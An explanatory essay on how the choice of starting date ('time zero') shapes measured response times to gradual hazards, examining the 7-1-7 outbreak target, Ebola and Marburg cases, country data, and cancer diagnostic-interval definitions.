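# The time-zero problem in measuring responses to gradual hazards

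## What a response clock measures, and what a gradual hazard does to it

A response-time measure records how long people take to notice a danger and act on it. Ambulance services, hospitals and public health agencies all build such measures in much the same way. They choose a few important moments in an emergency, called milestones, record when each one happened, and subtract to get the intervals between them. Public health researchers call the milestones and intervals together a timeliness metric.

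Time zero is the date or moment from which a response time runs. For many emergencies it causes little trouble. A fire brigade, for example, can count from the emergency call, which has a time stamp. But a gradual hazard, such as drug resistance, grows by degrees, and no single event marks its beginning. Anyone who wants to know how fast a government reacted must first decide when there was something to react to, and reasonable people can pick dates months or years apart.

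Outbreak control is a good place to start, since dozens of countries there now time themselves against one shared target.

### The 7-1-7 target

Under the 7-1-7 target, a health system should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within 7 days of notification.

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, give the working definitions. The emergence date is the day the outbreak began, under rules that differ by type of disease. The detection date is the day on which any source or system first recorded the event. The notification date is the day on which someone first reported it to a public health authority responsible for action. The seven actions are:

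- starting an investigation
- analyzing who is affected and assessing the risk
- getting laboratory confirmation of the cause
- treating patients and controlling infection in health facilities
- starting countermeasures in the affected communities
- informing and involving the public
- setting up a way to coordinate the response

Write t₀ for emergence, t_d for detection, t_n for notification and t_r1 to t_r7 for the dates of the seven actions. The three tests are then:

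- detection: t_d − t₀ ≤ 7 days
- notification: t_n − t_d ≤ 1 day
- response: max(t_r1, …, t_r7) − t_n ≤ 7 days

An event meets the full target only if it passes all three tests. This is hard because the maximum in the last line means the slowest action determines the response time. A team that finishes six actions on the first day and then waits three weeks for a laboratory result has a response time of three weeks. Laboratory confirmation comes late in this scheme, so a country can detect and notify an event before anyone knows what the disease is.

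Frieden, Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed the target in *7-1-7*, published in the *Lancet* during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was then at Resolve to Save Lives, a global health organization. They argued that existing frameworks measured what a country had, such as laboratories and surveillance systems, and that COVID-19 had shown this was not enough to predict how well the country would respond. They considered speed a better measure of the whole system, including parts that are hard to score, such as governance and quick access to money.

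Frieden and colleagues also had a political motive. They thought governments were reluctant to fund preparedness partly because nobody could show them progress in a simple number. Their model was the 90-90-90 goal for HIV, which was for 90% of infected people to know their status, 90% of those diagnosed to receive sustained treatment, and 90% of those treated to have undetectable virus. Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* points to another precedent, China's 1-3-7 target for eliminating malaria.

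The numbers came from past performance. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Resolve to Save Lives looked at a study of 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, in which the median time was 8 days to detection and 3 days to notification. It compared those times with the incubation periods of epidemic-prone diseases. The targets of seven days for detection and one day for notification were therefore somewhat faster than usual. The seven-day limit does not mark a biological change in an outbreak. For simplicity, the designers also chose a single target for all infectious diseases. The Alliance recommends it only for those diseases, so applying it to slower or more unusual hazards goes beyond the recommendation.

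Bochner and colleagues reviewed 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022, and found that only 27% met all three limits. Detection was on time in 54% of events and notification in 71%. Responders began at least one action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but completed the full set of response actions on time in only 49%. The five governments chose the events, so these percentages describe only the sample, not the countries as a whole.

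Uptake has still been quick. About half the world's countries have adopted the target or are moving toward it, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026). Amanda McClelland, who co-wrote the original proposal, gives a similar figure in Global Health NOW's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread*: Resolve to Save Lives has supported implementation in nearly 90 countries, with Europe notably absent. Both counts come from the target's promoters (Resolve to Save Lives hosts the Alliance's secretariat), and "adopted" can describe a country where implementation is far from complete. Zambia adopted 7-1-7 nationally in 2023, but by the time of the Alliance's summary only half its districts had coordination teams and just 20% had piloted the target. The World Health Organization (WHO) has nonetheless made 7-1-7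 an outcome indicator in its program of work for 2025–2028, and the Pandemic Fund, which gives grants for preparedness, has put it in its results framework.

### What an error in time zero does

In May 2026 Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine, crossed from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) into Uganda. Two months later, Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026) reconstructed Uganda's response in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*. They dated the first confirmed cross-border case to 8 May and used that as the emergence date. On 14 May a community leader alerted the head of the health service, which counted as both detection and notification. Responders completed the last of the seven actions on 16 May, and Uganda passed all three tests.

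Now suppose that investigators discover an earlier infected traveler, who crossed on 6 May. (Nobody has reported such a person; the date is only for illustration.)

| Interval | Limit | Emergence on 8 May | Emergence on 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days, met | 8 days, missed |
| Notification | 1 day | under 1 day, met | under 1 day, met |
| Response | 7 days | 2 days, met | 2 days, met |

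Moving t₀ doesn't change the later intervals, because t₀ appears in only one of the three subtractions. The detection date ends one interval and begins the next, so moving it a day later adds a day to detection and takes a day off notification. An error in t₀ has no such offset. In the table, moving t₀ by two days turns a pass into a fail, although nobody in Uganda acted any more slowly. The measured delay, meaning the interval that goes into the report, depends on the choice of time zero as well as on how fast people acted.

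Errors in time zero matter more when the time limit is shorter. WHO (2026) has announced a new goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand emerging threats within 24 hours of their appearance. A one-day error in time zero would be as long as that entire limit.

For the Congolese side of the same outbreak, Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, measured the delay from three starting dates to 14 May, when the national laboratory in Kinshasa found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 blood samples. The delay was 20 days from the earliest documented symptoms on 24 April, 9 days from the first community signal, a social media alert on 5 May about unexplained deaths, and 6 days from the official alert on 8 May. The 20 days shouldn't be compared with Uganda's 6, because a laboratory result is a later milestone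 than 7-1-7's detection date. Under the 7-1-7 rule, the 5 May alert would arguably count as detection, 11 days after the earliest documented symptoms.

A very short measured delay can be just as hard to interpret. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports a median detection time of 0 days for 1,435 events in Thailand, so at least half of those events have the same emergence and detection dates. Either excellent surveillance or a habit of recording the day of discovery as the day of emergence would produce that figure, and the median alone cannot distinguish between them. Who records the dates therefore matters. In the five-country study, officials responsible for detecting and responding to the events also identified the milestone dates, and Bochner and colleagues acknowledge that self-assessment may have made the results look better.

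Events with no emergence date are left out of the results rather than scored badly. Bochner and colleagues analyzed only events with complete dates for emergence, detection and notification. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard*, which pools data from more than 30 countries, likewise shows events with a documented emergence date. The hazards whose beginnings are hardest to date are therefore the least likely to appear in the published figures.

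### A start that nobody saw, and no start at all

People who complain that nobody knows when a hazard began may mean either of two things, and the remedies are different.

Sometimes a hazard has a definite start, but nobody sees it. An Ebola outbreak begins on the day a particular person catches the virus, and for the DRC outbreak that day is still unknown. The person with symptoms on 24 April was a health worker, and health workers usually catch Ebola from patients, so somebody else was probably ill earlier. When the government declared the outbreak on 15 May, it had already counted 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Those counts are hard to reconcile with a first infection only three weeks before, even if many of the suspected cases were not Ebola. In mid-August, investigators were still looking into deaths from before the outbreak was recognized, according to *Beyond Ebola Virus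 in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*. How long the virus spread unnoticed matters in practice, because by 6 October the DRC had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

The first infection happened on a particular date, even though that date is unknown. Interviews, stored blood samples and genetic sequencing can help narrow it down. If two epidemiologists place the first infection in different weeks, at least one of them is wrong.

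Other hazards have no sharp start. Suppose 2% of cases of some infection resist the standard antibiotic, and that share rises by two percentage points a year. A health ministry that could test every patient perfectly every day would know the share on any date, but it would still have no date on which the hazard began. An official who counts from 5% puts time zero a year and a half into the rise, while one who counts from 10% puts it at four years, even if they agree on every measurement. The first resistant bacterium did appear on a particular day, but a single resistant bacterium is not yet a public health problem. An AI model's skill at a dangerous task may rise in the same way from one version to the next.

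Researchers can distinguish a hazard whose start went unobserved from one with no sharp start by asking whether better information would reduce the error in the start date. It would in the first case. In the second it would not help, and they have to choose a convention and defend it. Researchers who confuse the two cases either search for a date that does not exist or dismiss all start dates as arbitrary when one is correct but unknown.

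Many real hazards have some of both. Some diseases circulate at a low level all the time, and for these 7-1-7 dates emergence from a predetermined rise above the usual number of cases. The target therefore already relies on a convention for some of the hazards it covers. The popular wording, which Global Health NOW gives as detection "within seven days of the first case", omits this convention, even though a disease that is always present has no useful first case.

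### Four places to start the clock

There are four main candidates for time zero, and each has a serious rationale:

- Start at emergence: count from the date the hazard began, even if someone has to work it out afterwards, because the time before anyone noticed is part of the delay.
- Start at the first signal: count from the earliest recorded sign that a hazard may exist, because nobody can respond to a danger that has given no sign.
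- Start at confirmation: count from the point at which a test, a set of criteria or an official body establishes that the hazard is real, because many signals come to nothing.
- Start at a threshold fixed in advance: choose beforehand the level of some measured quantity whose crossing will count as the start, and keep several clocks running so that the judgment does not hang on one date.

Their defenders disagree on three questions. The first is how precisely anyone can locate the start of a gradual change. If the start can only be placed somewhere within an eight-month period, a limit of seven days from emergence means very little. The second concerns backdating, which is moving a recorded date earlier after new information turns up. Backdating can make a response that met its target in June miss it in September, even though nobody did anything differently, and it affects some of the four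 candidates more than others. The third is whether an AI capability has a start date at all, since what a model can do depends partly on elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring a skill out.

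## Starting the clock when the hazard emerges

A hazard can do much of its damage before anyone notices it. In late 2002 influenza spread through Bosobolo, a district of the DRC that a rebel group controlled and where few people could reach a clinic. A local charity raised the alarm after 80 days, and antibiotics could have prevented a large share of the deaths. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* (Bruckner and Checchi, 2011) describes this outbreak and 37 others, including a measles outbreak in northern Sudan that the authorities detected when it was almost over. A clock that starts at the first alert would leave out those 80 days in Bosobolo and nearly all of the Sudanese outbreak.

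Suppose cases double every week until control measures begin. After D days without control, the number of new cases per week has grown by a factor of 2^(D/7). If one country takes 28 days to notice an outbreak and 2 more to start control measures, D is 30 and the factor is about 20. If another country notices after 2 days and takes 28 more to act, D is again 30. Measured from detection, the response time would be 2 days for the first country and 28 for the second, although the damage is the same.

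Starting the clock at the first signal can also make a country with poor surveillance look better than it is. If a health ministry closes half its reporting posts, the first signals will tend to arrive later, and the clock will start later too. If the clock starts when the hazard emerges, the closures should lengthen the measured detection time.

The causes of slow detection also tend to arise before anyone records anything. In the five-country study, Bochner and colleagues counted 41 bottlenecks to detection. The most common, with 12 mentions, was that health workers did not suspect the disease. In Thailand, the most common was that patients put off seeking care. An agency that starts the clock at the first record has little reason to look for either problem.

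### One name for three kinds of date

So the case for emergence is strong, provided that people can say when a hazard emerged. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide*, written for the staff who record the dates, has a separate rule for each of three types of event:

- For an endemic disease, one that is always present in the area, emergence is the date when new cases rose above their usual level by a predetermined amount.
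- For a non-endemic disease, it is the date when the first patient, or the first patient with a known link to the outbreak, began to have symptoms.
- For any other health threat, it is the date when the threat first met the country's existing criteria for a reportable event.

These rules start the clock at quite different events. First symptoms occur in one person, and an investigator can ask about them. The date of a rise above the usual level comes from case statistics and depends on how large a rise the authorities decided to count. The third date depends on reporting rules, so a ministry could change it by rewriting them.

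The first-symptom rule comes closest to counting all the hidden time, though it still leaves out the incubation period. The rule for endemic diseases leaves out more, because cases may climb for months below the chosen level and none of that time counts as delay. This is awkward because a slow rise in a familiar disease is the most gradual kind of hazard that 7-1-7 covers, and also the kind with the most growth before the defined point of "emergence".

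The detection interval also measures different things depending on whether the disease is endemic. For a non-endemic disease, it includes the time a patient takes to seek care and the time a clinician takes to suspect something unusual. For an endemic disease, as in the guide's example of malaria cases passing an alert threshold, it is mostly the time the district takes to add up its figures.

The rule depends on how each country classifies the disease. Suppose the first patient in an outbreak falls ill on 1 March, cases pass the alert level on 22 March, and nobody records the outbreak until 25 March. A country that classes the disease as non-endemic counts from 1 March, reports a detection time of 24 days and misses the target, while a neighbor that classes it as endemic counts from 22 March, reports 3 days and meets the target.

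The guide is also inconsistent about the third type. It defines a contaminated food product as emerging when it first meets the reporting criteria, but its worked example uses the earliest symptoms among people exposed to the product. If a country requires a report only when two people fall ill from the same food, the threat emerges with the second person's illness under the definition but with the first person's under the example. The two agree only where a single illness makes the event reportable. Staff could therefore enter different dates for the same event, depending on whether they follow the definition or the example.

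### What the five-country figures can tell

Bochner and colleagues applied the same three rules to their 41 events. The median time from emergence to detection was 6 days, with a range of 0 to 157 days. The longest delay was for an outbreak of a vaccine-preventable disease, and starting the clock at detection would have left more than five months out of its record.

The median varied widely by type of disease. It was 38 days for vector-borne diseases (those spread by insects and ticks), 16 days for vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles and polio, 6 days for viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever, and 1 day for diseases from food and water. The groups are small, with five vector-borne outbreaks and ten vaccine-preventable ones, so a couple of unusual events could shift a median a lot.

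Fieldhouse, Nakiire and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, warn that intervals like the 38 days for vector-borne disease may reflect the pathogen more than the responders' performance. In their data from 81 Ugandan outbreaks, viral hemorrhagic fevers took a median of 4 days to detect, against 2 days for other diseases, but once detected they got a laboratory diagnosis faster. Ugandan health workers took these fevers seriously, so the slower detection may have more to do with early symptoms that resemble those of more common illnesses.

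Measles may be endemic in one of the five countries and not in another, and the published medians do not separate events dated by first symptoms from events dated by a rise in cases. Part of the gap between disease groups could therefore come from the rules for dating an event's start.

### How earlier studies dated the start

Researchers timed outbreaks well before 7-1-7, and they handled endemic disease in three ways. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) reused the definitions of a 2010 study by Chan and colleagues. Both studies avoided the problem by leaving out endemic and seasonal diseases, and they also left out single cases. Bruckner and Checchi split the definition in two, much as 7-1-7 later did. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and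 colleagues, 2020) started the clock at the first case's symptoms for every disease. It covered 296 outbreaks and helped to set the 7-1-7 numbers.

| Study | Start of the outbreak | What ends the interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kluberg and colleagues | Earliest symptoms, hospital stay or medical visit | Earliest sign of discovery, including a medical visit, laboratory result or news report | 20 days (23 in the 2010 study) |
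| Bruckner and Checchi | First case's symptoms, or the crossing of an outbreak threshold if the disease is endemic | Report to the highest appropriate authority | 29 days |
| Impouma and colleagues | Symptoms of the first case that investigators found | Alert to national authorities | 8 days |
| Bochner and colleagues | The three 7-1-7 rules | First record in any system | 6 days |

The studies cover different places and diseases, and they define both the start and the end of the interval differently, so the steady improvement in the last column may not reflect real progress. For example, the 7-1-7 interval ends with a note in a clinic's logbook, while the interval Bruckner and Checchi used could continue until a report reached the capital.

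Trends within one study are safer because the definitions stay fixed. Impouma and colleagues found that the median time to detection fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 days in 2019. But the share of outbreaks with usable dates also fell over those years, from 73% to 54%, which makes the trend less certain.

When a disease circulates all year, the "first case" under their single rule depends on how far back the investigators look. The rule also counts the time before there are enough cases to call an outbreak. Under the African surveillance guidelines, one confirmed case is enough for cholera, but most vaccine-preventable diseases need several. Impouma and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the median was 28 days for vaccine-preventable diseases and 2 days for food- and waterborne diseases. Starting the clock at the outbreak threshold would have removed some of that difference without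 any change in how people behaved.

The 2010 definitions create a different problem because they allow a medical visit to mark both the start of an outbreak and its discovery. If the records give the date of a patient's visit but not of the first symptoms, the same visit can supply both dates, and the measured delay is zero.

Records like that are common. Impouma and colleagues could calculate a detection time for only 184 of their 296 outbreaks. In *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states*, 51 of 76 outbreaks had no date for the first patient's symptoms. That review also found few reports from countries where cholera is always present, probably because start dates there are hard to establish.

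Better record-keeping solves part of this. South Sudan adopted 7-1-7 in August 2023 and then applied it to older outbreaks. According to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, two of the nine earlier outbreaks in the analysis had a complete set of dates, compared with seven of the nine after adoption. People seem to record more dates once they are asked to, but Thailand's results give some reason to doubt that they record the right ones.

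### Thailand's median of zero

Thailand's median detection time was 0 days, meaning less than one day, across the 1,299 events between January 2024 and June 2025 that had the necessary dates. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 6 days across 134 events in Liberia, which used the same three-part definition over the same 18 months.

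Thailand's much stronger health system doesn't explain the gap very well, because Liberia did better on the next step. It notified the authorities within a day in 98% of events, compared with 73% in Thailand. The mix of diseases also differed, with mpox making up about 61% of the Liberian events.

A recorded delay of zero days between emergence and detection can be accurate. Food poisoning comes on fast and sends people to a doctor. Staff can see an outbreak in a school or a prison, and detection in those settings was on time in 96% and 98% of events. For an endemic disease, a health office that checks its figures daily could record a rise in cases on the day it happens.

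Other zeros are harder to believe. About 66% of the Thai events involved a single patient. Under the first-symptom rule, a zero for such an event means that the patient fell ill, sought care and was recorded within a day. Yet the median was 0 for vaccine-preventable diseases, mostly pertussis (whooping cough), diphtheria and measles. Pertussis usually starts like an ordinary cold, and the measles rash tends to appear several days after the fever. It would be surprising if half of these patients had reached a clinic and raised suspicion on their first day of symptoms. The rule for endemic diseases doesn't do much to explain these zeros either, because one patient rarely exceeds the usual level unless the authorities have set the alert level at a single case.

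A simpler explanation is that staff sometimes entered the date of the hospital visit as the date of emergence. The interviews in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* make this plausible. One interviewee said that staff had asked for definitions of "emergence date" and "detection date", and wondered which date to use when a patient falls ill one day and comes to the hospital on another. Another interviewee found the manual unclear on which events count as endemic. Regional staff also entered the dates after the fact, from reports that provinces and districts had written for other purposes.

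Eight specially trained consultants checked the study's data for every event, which should have caught typing errors and impossible dates. But a consultant reading the original report could not supply the date symptoms began if the report never mentioned it.

For dangerous and emerging diseases, such as suspected Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), the median was 5 days rather than zero. Thai law requires an investigation of the listed dangerous diseases within 12 hours of a report, so for these events, unlike the others, someone probably asked the patient when the illness began. Five days is also close to Liberia's 6 and to the median of the five-country study. The 5-day median may be a better guide than the national figure to how long detection takes in Thailand, though the published data are not enough to tell. A breakdown of detection times by the emergence rule staff applied would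 help a great deal.

### Slow diseases

One Thai interviewee thought 7-1-7 was unsuitable for slow-developing diseases such as leprosy and extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Leprosy can incubate for years, and its first sign may be a pale patch of skin that the patient ignores. If the clock starts when that patch appears, nearly every case will miss a seven-day limit by months or years, so the limit can't be used to tell good clinics from bad ones.

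That objection applies more to the limit than to the starting date. Years of undetected leprosy are a real delay, and a health ministry would want to know whether the typical delay was two years or six. Emergence could still be the right time zero for leprosy if the limit were set in months instead of at seven days. The Thai team takes a similar view of the metric's scope and proposes that the country define which diseases and events to include.

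A longer limit would not be enough for a hazard with no sharp start, such as rising antibiotic resistance, because there is no first symptom to count from. Users of 7-1-7 have to set the start date using its rules about predetermined increases and reportable criteria instead.

### A date that comes too late to act on

The practical objection is that responders often don't know the emergence date when they need to act. The 7-1-7 Alliance concedes that this date is often still unknown when someone first detects an event. Investigators work it out afterwards and may revise it as they find earlier cases.

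Defenders can accept all of this, because health workers can respond to a suspected case without knowing the emergence date. Officials use the date afterward, when they review what slowed the response, and a rough date is often good enough for that. If patients waited about three weeks before seeking care, the lesson is the same whether the true figure was 19 days or 23.

This is a good reply when 7-1-7 is used for learning, but countries and funders also use it for other purposes. Bochner and colleagues recommend it for monitoring events in real time, when the emergence date is least certain. An error of four days in that date can decide whether an event passes or fails the seven-day limit, but it matters much less in a discussion of bottlenecks.

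How much this matters depends on how often two competent people, given the same records, would choose the same emergence date. Bochner and colleagues said in 2023 that they would assess this inter-rater reliability, but more than three years later no such assessment seems to have appeared. This is a little odd, because their study had two raters score every bottleneck against a standard list of health-system capacities and settle their disagreements by discussion. For the dates that officials supplied, the study relied on a one-day workshop in each country to validate the findings.

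The closest thing to a test of how reliably people date emergence comes from work in Uganda by Fieldhouse and colleagues. One team member extracted all the milestone dates, and the team acknowledges that her interpretation could have biased the results. She had earlier worked on a study of thousands of outbreak reports, for which three investigators did exercises to validate how they read the dates. That is some reassurance about her training, but the exercises don't provide an error rate for emergence dates under the 7-1-7 rules.

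A proper test would need few resources. The form in *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, another Ugandan study, has a column for explaining how the team arrived at each date. Two reviewers could date the same 50 events from the original records without seeing each other's answers, then use those explanations to find out where and why they disagreed. The seven-day limit would be fairly reliable if their dates were usually within a day of each other, but many of the published passes and failures would mean very little if the dates were often a week apart.

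## Starting the clock at the first signal

Suppose a community health worker visits a home and finds a child who can suddenly no longer move one leg. She suspects polio and writes it in her logbook that afternoon. The virus may have been spreading in the district for two months, but she couldn't have known that. A reviewer who starts the clock at the logbook entry measures only how long she and her colleagues took to act, while one who starts it at emergence also counts the two months before she found the child.

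People who would start the clock at the first signal, here the logbook entry, think that is fair. It makes sense to judge responders only on what they could have known, and before the first signal they had nothing to respond to. But this is a better defense of the health worker than of her ministry, which is partly responsible for how late the signal came.

The other, practical advantage is that a first record is a dated document, such as a logbook entry, a laboratory request form or a note of a call to a hotline. Two reviewers who read the same form should find the same date, whereas a date of first symptoms depends on a patient's memory or an investigator's reconstruction. The record also exists from the first day, so a manager can use it during the outbreak.

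7-1-7 already contains a clock of this kind, because its one-day limit for notification runs from the first record.

### Why suspicion is enough

A clinician who suspects Ebola can isolate the patient, call the district office and send a blood sample for testing before anyone knows whether the suspicion is right. The 7-1-7 Alliance therefore counts a recorded suspicion as detection and treats laboratory confirmation as one of the seven response actions.

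If detection is dated from laboratory confirmation, a response can appear to start before the outbreak was detected. This would have happened in the 2023 outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in the Kagera region of Tanzania. According to *Implementation of early warning, alert and response* (Musyani, Mwakapasa and colleagues, 2025), a fisherman fell ill on 27 February. On 15 March, after five deaths, a community health worker reported the unexplained illness through a phone app. The response began the next day, three days before a mobile laboratory confirmed the virus on 19 March.

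Counting suspicion as detection also avoids blaming alert clinicians for laboratory delays. The 7-1-7 Alliance's 2023 *FAQ* made an exception where only confirmed cases are reportable, allowing detection to be dated from a positive laboratory result. The Alliance's later guide to milestone dates has no such exception.

Practice is mixed too. In South Sudan, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, a non-endemic disease counts as an outbreak only once a case is confirmed. Officials in the five-country study by Bochner and colleagues four times listed slow laboratory confirmation as a bottleneck to detection. Under a strict suspicion rule, a slow laboratory could hardly have delayed detection of any disease that a clinician can recognize. Jetoh and colleagues report that four outbreaks in Liberia never entered the 7-1-7 records, mainly because of laboratory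 delays. A clock that starts at suspicion could have timed at least the first steps of those responses.

If a clinician records a suspected case of one reportable disease and the patient turns out to have another, the detection date does not change. Thailand also counts some events in which the suspected disease was absent. The late notifications in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* include 19 suspected cases of MERS and one of Lassa fever, and all 20 patients tested negative. Those reports were still late, because responders are judged on what they could have known when the reports were due, and nobody had the test results then.

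### Two lost days

"First recorded by any source or in any system" leaves open whether a record counts before a person has read it. The 7-1-7 Alliance gives two examples that imply opposite answers.

In one example, software that scans the media logs a news article on 4 January 2023. An analyst identifies it as a signal on 6 January and enters it in a logbook, so the detection date is 6 January. In the other example, figures in a surveillance database show that a district passed its alert threshold on 4 February. No analyst notices until 6 February, but the detection date is still 4 February.

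In both cases a computer held the information for two days while nobody looked at it. What happens to those two days depends on the detection date:

| | News article | Threshold crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Software holds the information | 4 January | 4 February |
| Analyst notices it | 6 January | 6 February |
| Detection date | 6 January | 4 February |
| Where the two days count | Detection, limit 7 days | Notification, limit 1 day |
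| Result if the analyst reports it the same day | Both limits met, if the software logged the article within 5 days of emergence | Notification limit missed |

The two days use up part of the seven-day allowance for the news article, which may not matter. But they exceed the one-day allowance for the threshold crossing, so that event fails however quickly the analyst acts after noticing.

The difference is defensible. Scanning software collects articles in bulk, and someone has to pick out the ones that count as signals. A threshold crossing counts as a signal without further judgment because the authorities set the threshold in advance.

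The Alliance's own wording doesn't follow this reasoning consistently, however. The definition in its guide to milestone dates includes detection by a media scanning system as an example of a first record. But in the guide's worked example, a measles outbreak goes on for three weeks while nobody adds up the cases, and detection comes only when an analyst records a newspaper report about the deaths of several children. So case figures that nobody has added up don't count as detection, but a total that software has compared with a threshold does, even if no one has seen it.

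This creates an incentive against faster detection. Suppose a district replaces a clerk who adds up cases by hand with a program that does it automatically. The detection date moves earlier, but any delay before staff look at the screen now counts against the one-day notification limit, whereas the clerk's delay counted against the seven-day detection limit. The switch could therefore cause the district to start failing the notification test.

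The clock should start on the 4th in both examples if the standard is "what they could have known", since the analyst could have looked that day. If the standard is what a person actually knew, it should start on the 6th in both. Using either standard consistently would be easier to defend than the current mixture, and a country could record both dates with almost no extra work.

### How many alarms are false

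Very few signals in South Sudan turn out to be outbreaks. Between August 2023, when the country adopted 7-1-7, and July 2025, its reporting system received 414,057 alerts. Staff verified 7% of them, or about 29,000, and nine turned out to be outbreaks, or one for roughly every 46,000 alerts. In the previous decade, the system received more than a million alerts, of which staff verified 27%, and the country had 25 outbreaks.

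Staff verified 7% of alerts in the South Sudan study, but the rest were not necessarily false, because the study does not report whether staff checked and dismissed them or never checked them. Official weekly figures suggest that "verified" may just mean "checked". WHO's *Weekly Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response (IDSR) Epidemiological Bulletin* (2025) lists 199 alerts for the first week of September 2025, 73% of them verified, and credits local teams for verifying most of theirs. That week, staff in Lakes state verified all 33 of their alerts, while staff in Warrap state verified none of their 17. Such a sharp difference is unlikely to come only from how many alerts were true in each state.

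The verified share also varies widely from week to week. It was 42% in WHO's *South Sudan IDSR Weekly Bulletin Week 40* (2025) and 85% in WHO's *South Sudan IDSR Weekly Bulletin Week 2* (2026). These bulletins count between 107 and 199 alerts a week, while the study's total averages about 4,000 a week, so the two sources are probably counting different things. The meaning of "alert" also varies between systems. In South Sudan, an alert comes before verification. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* sets out definitions based on WHO's, in which a signal is unverified information, an event is a verified signal, and an alert is an event that needs a response.

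The Tanzanian figures are easier to interpret. After the government declared the Marburg outbreak, health workers handed out 6,260 cards listing the symptoms and asked people to report anything suspicious. Musyani and colleagues counted 176 signals by the end of May. Of these, 48 met the case definition, 37 led to a laboratory test, and one test was positive. Fever and headache were the most common symptoms, and many illnesses cause both. For a disease that had killed six of the nine people known to have caught it, 175 false alarms may be acceptable to find one true case, but a health service could not handle the same ratio for every disease it monitors.

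Starting the clock at the first signal doesn't commit staff to a full response. In most cases, the right response to a signal is a phone call that closes the matter. Under 7-1-7, staff can also mark a response action as not applicable if the event turns out to be low-risk.

A different problem is that nobody times the response to false alarms. South Sudan's officials applied 7-1-7 to nine outbreaks and not to the other 414,048 alerts, so the results don't show how fast staff dealt with the ones that weren't outbreaks. A country could make its detection dates earlier by recording every fever as a possible outbreak, and the metric would show the earlier detection but not the extra false alarms. More importantly, once an outbreak is known, someone has to go back through the alerts and decide which was its first signal.

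### Missing records

A first record also does not always provide a date, because documents go missing. Of South Sudan's 25 outbreaks before it adopted 7-1-7, 16 had no usable dates. Of the other nine, seven had a detection date but only three had a notification date. All nine outbreaks that came after adoption had a detection date, and eight had a notification date.

The detection date was the most likely to survive, which helps anyone who wants to start the clock there, but measuring an interval also requires an end date. In six of the nine earlier outbreaks, staff could not have calculated how long notification took, even if they knew exactly when the first record was made. The gap was widest for animal diseases, where four of five outbreaks had a detection date, one had a notification date and none had a response date.

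First records that do exist can also be misleading, because starting the clock when someone makes a record slightly rewards making it late. A nurse who suspects a problem on Monday and reports it on Wednesday misses the one-day limit if she wrote down her suspicion on Monday, but meets it if she waited until Wednesday to write it down. Most nurses wouldn't delay a record for this reason. Automatic timestamps make entries harder to change afterwards, though they don't stop anyone from waiting to make them.

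### First symptom and first presentation in cancer

Cancer researchers have faced the same difficulty for longer, and cancer usually develops more gradually than an outbreak. They want to know how much time passes between the first sign of a tumor and its treatment, but for years each team chose its own starting point. *The Aarhus statement* (Weller, Vedsted and colleagues, 2012) set out definitions that an international group agreed on after three meetings and a literature review.

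They define the date of first symptom as the time when the patient first notices bodily changes or symptoms. This sounds like a single date, but the group found several inside it:

- the date the patient noticed the first bodily change
- the date the patient noticed the first symptom
- the date the patient saw a reason to discuss it with a health professional
- the date the patient noticed the first "alarm" symptom, meaning one that carries a high risk of cancer

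A man's digestion might change in January. He might begin to think of it as a symptom in March, decide in May that he should see a doctor, and notice blood in June. Any of these four dates, spread over five months, could be the date of his "first symptom". The Aarhus group asked researchers to state which date they had used, but did not choose one for them. This at least lets a reader see why two studies disagree.

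The date of first presentation is closer to what defenders of the first signal mean. It is the point at which it would have been "at least possible" for the clinician to start an investigation or a referral, given the patient's symptoms, history and other risk factors, even if the clinician suspected nothing. This definition uses the "could have known" standard and is stricter than 7-1-7's rule, which would not count a consultation as detection if no suspicion was recorded.

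The group also wanted researchers to stop using the term "patient delay" and to split the time before the first consultation into an appraisal interval, in which the patient works out what a bodily change means, and a help-seeking interval, in which the patient acts on that conclusion. The split is useful because the two intervals need different remedies. A leaflet about symptoms might shorten the appraisal interval, but it won't help someone who already suspects cancer and cannot get an appointment.

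Six years later, some of the same researchers tested whether people could answer questions based on these definitions. For *The Aarhus statement on cancer diagnostic research*, Coxon, Campbell and colleagues (2018) ran focus groups with 25 cancer patients and 18 people without cancer, and interviewed four family doctors and six researchers. Many of the questions still left people unsure, especially when symptoms were vague or there were several.

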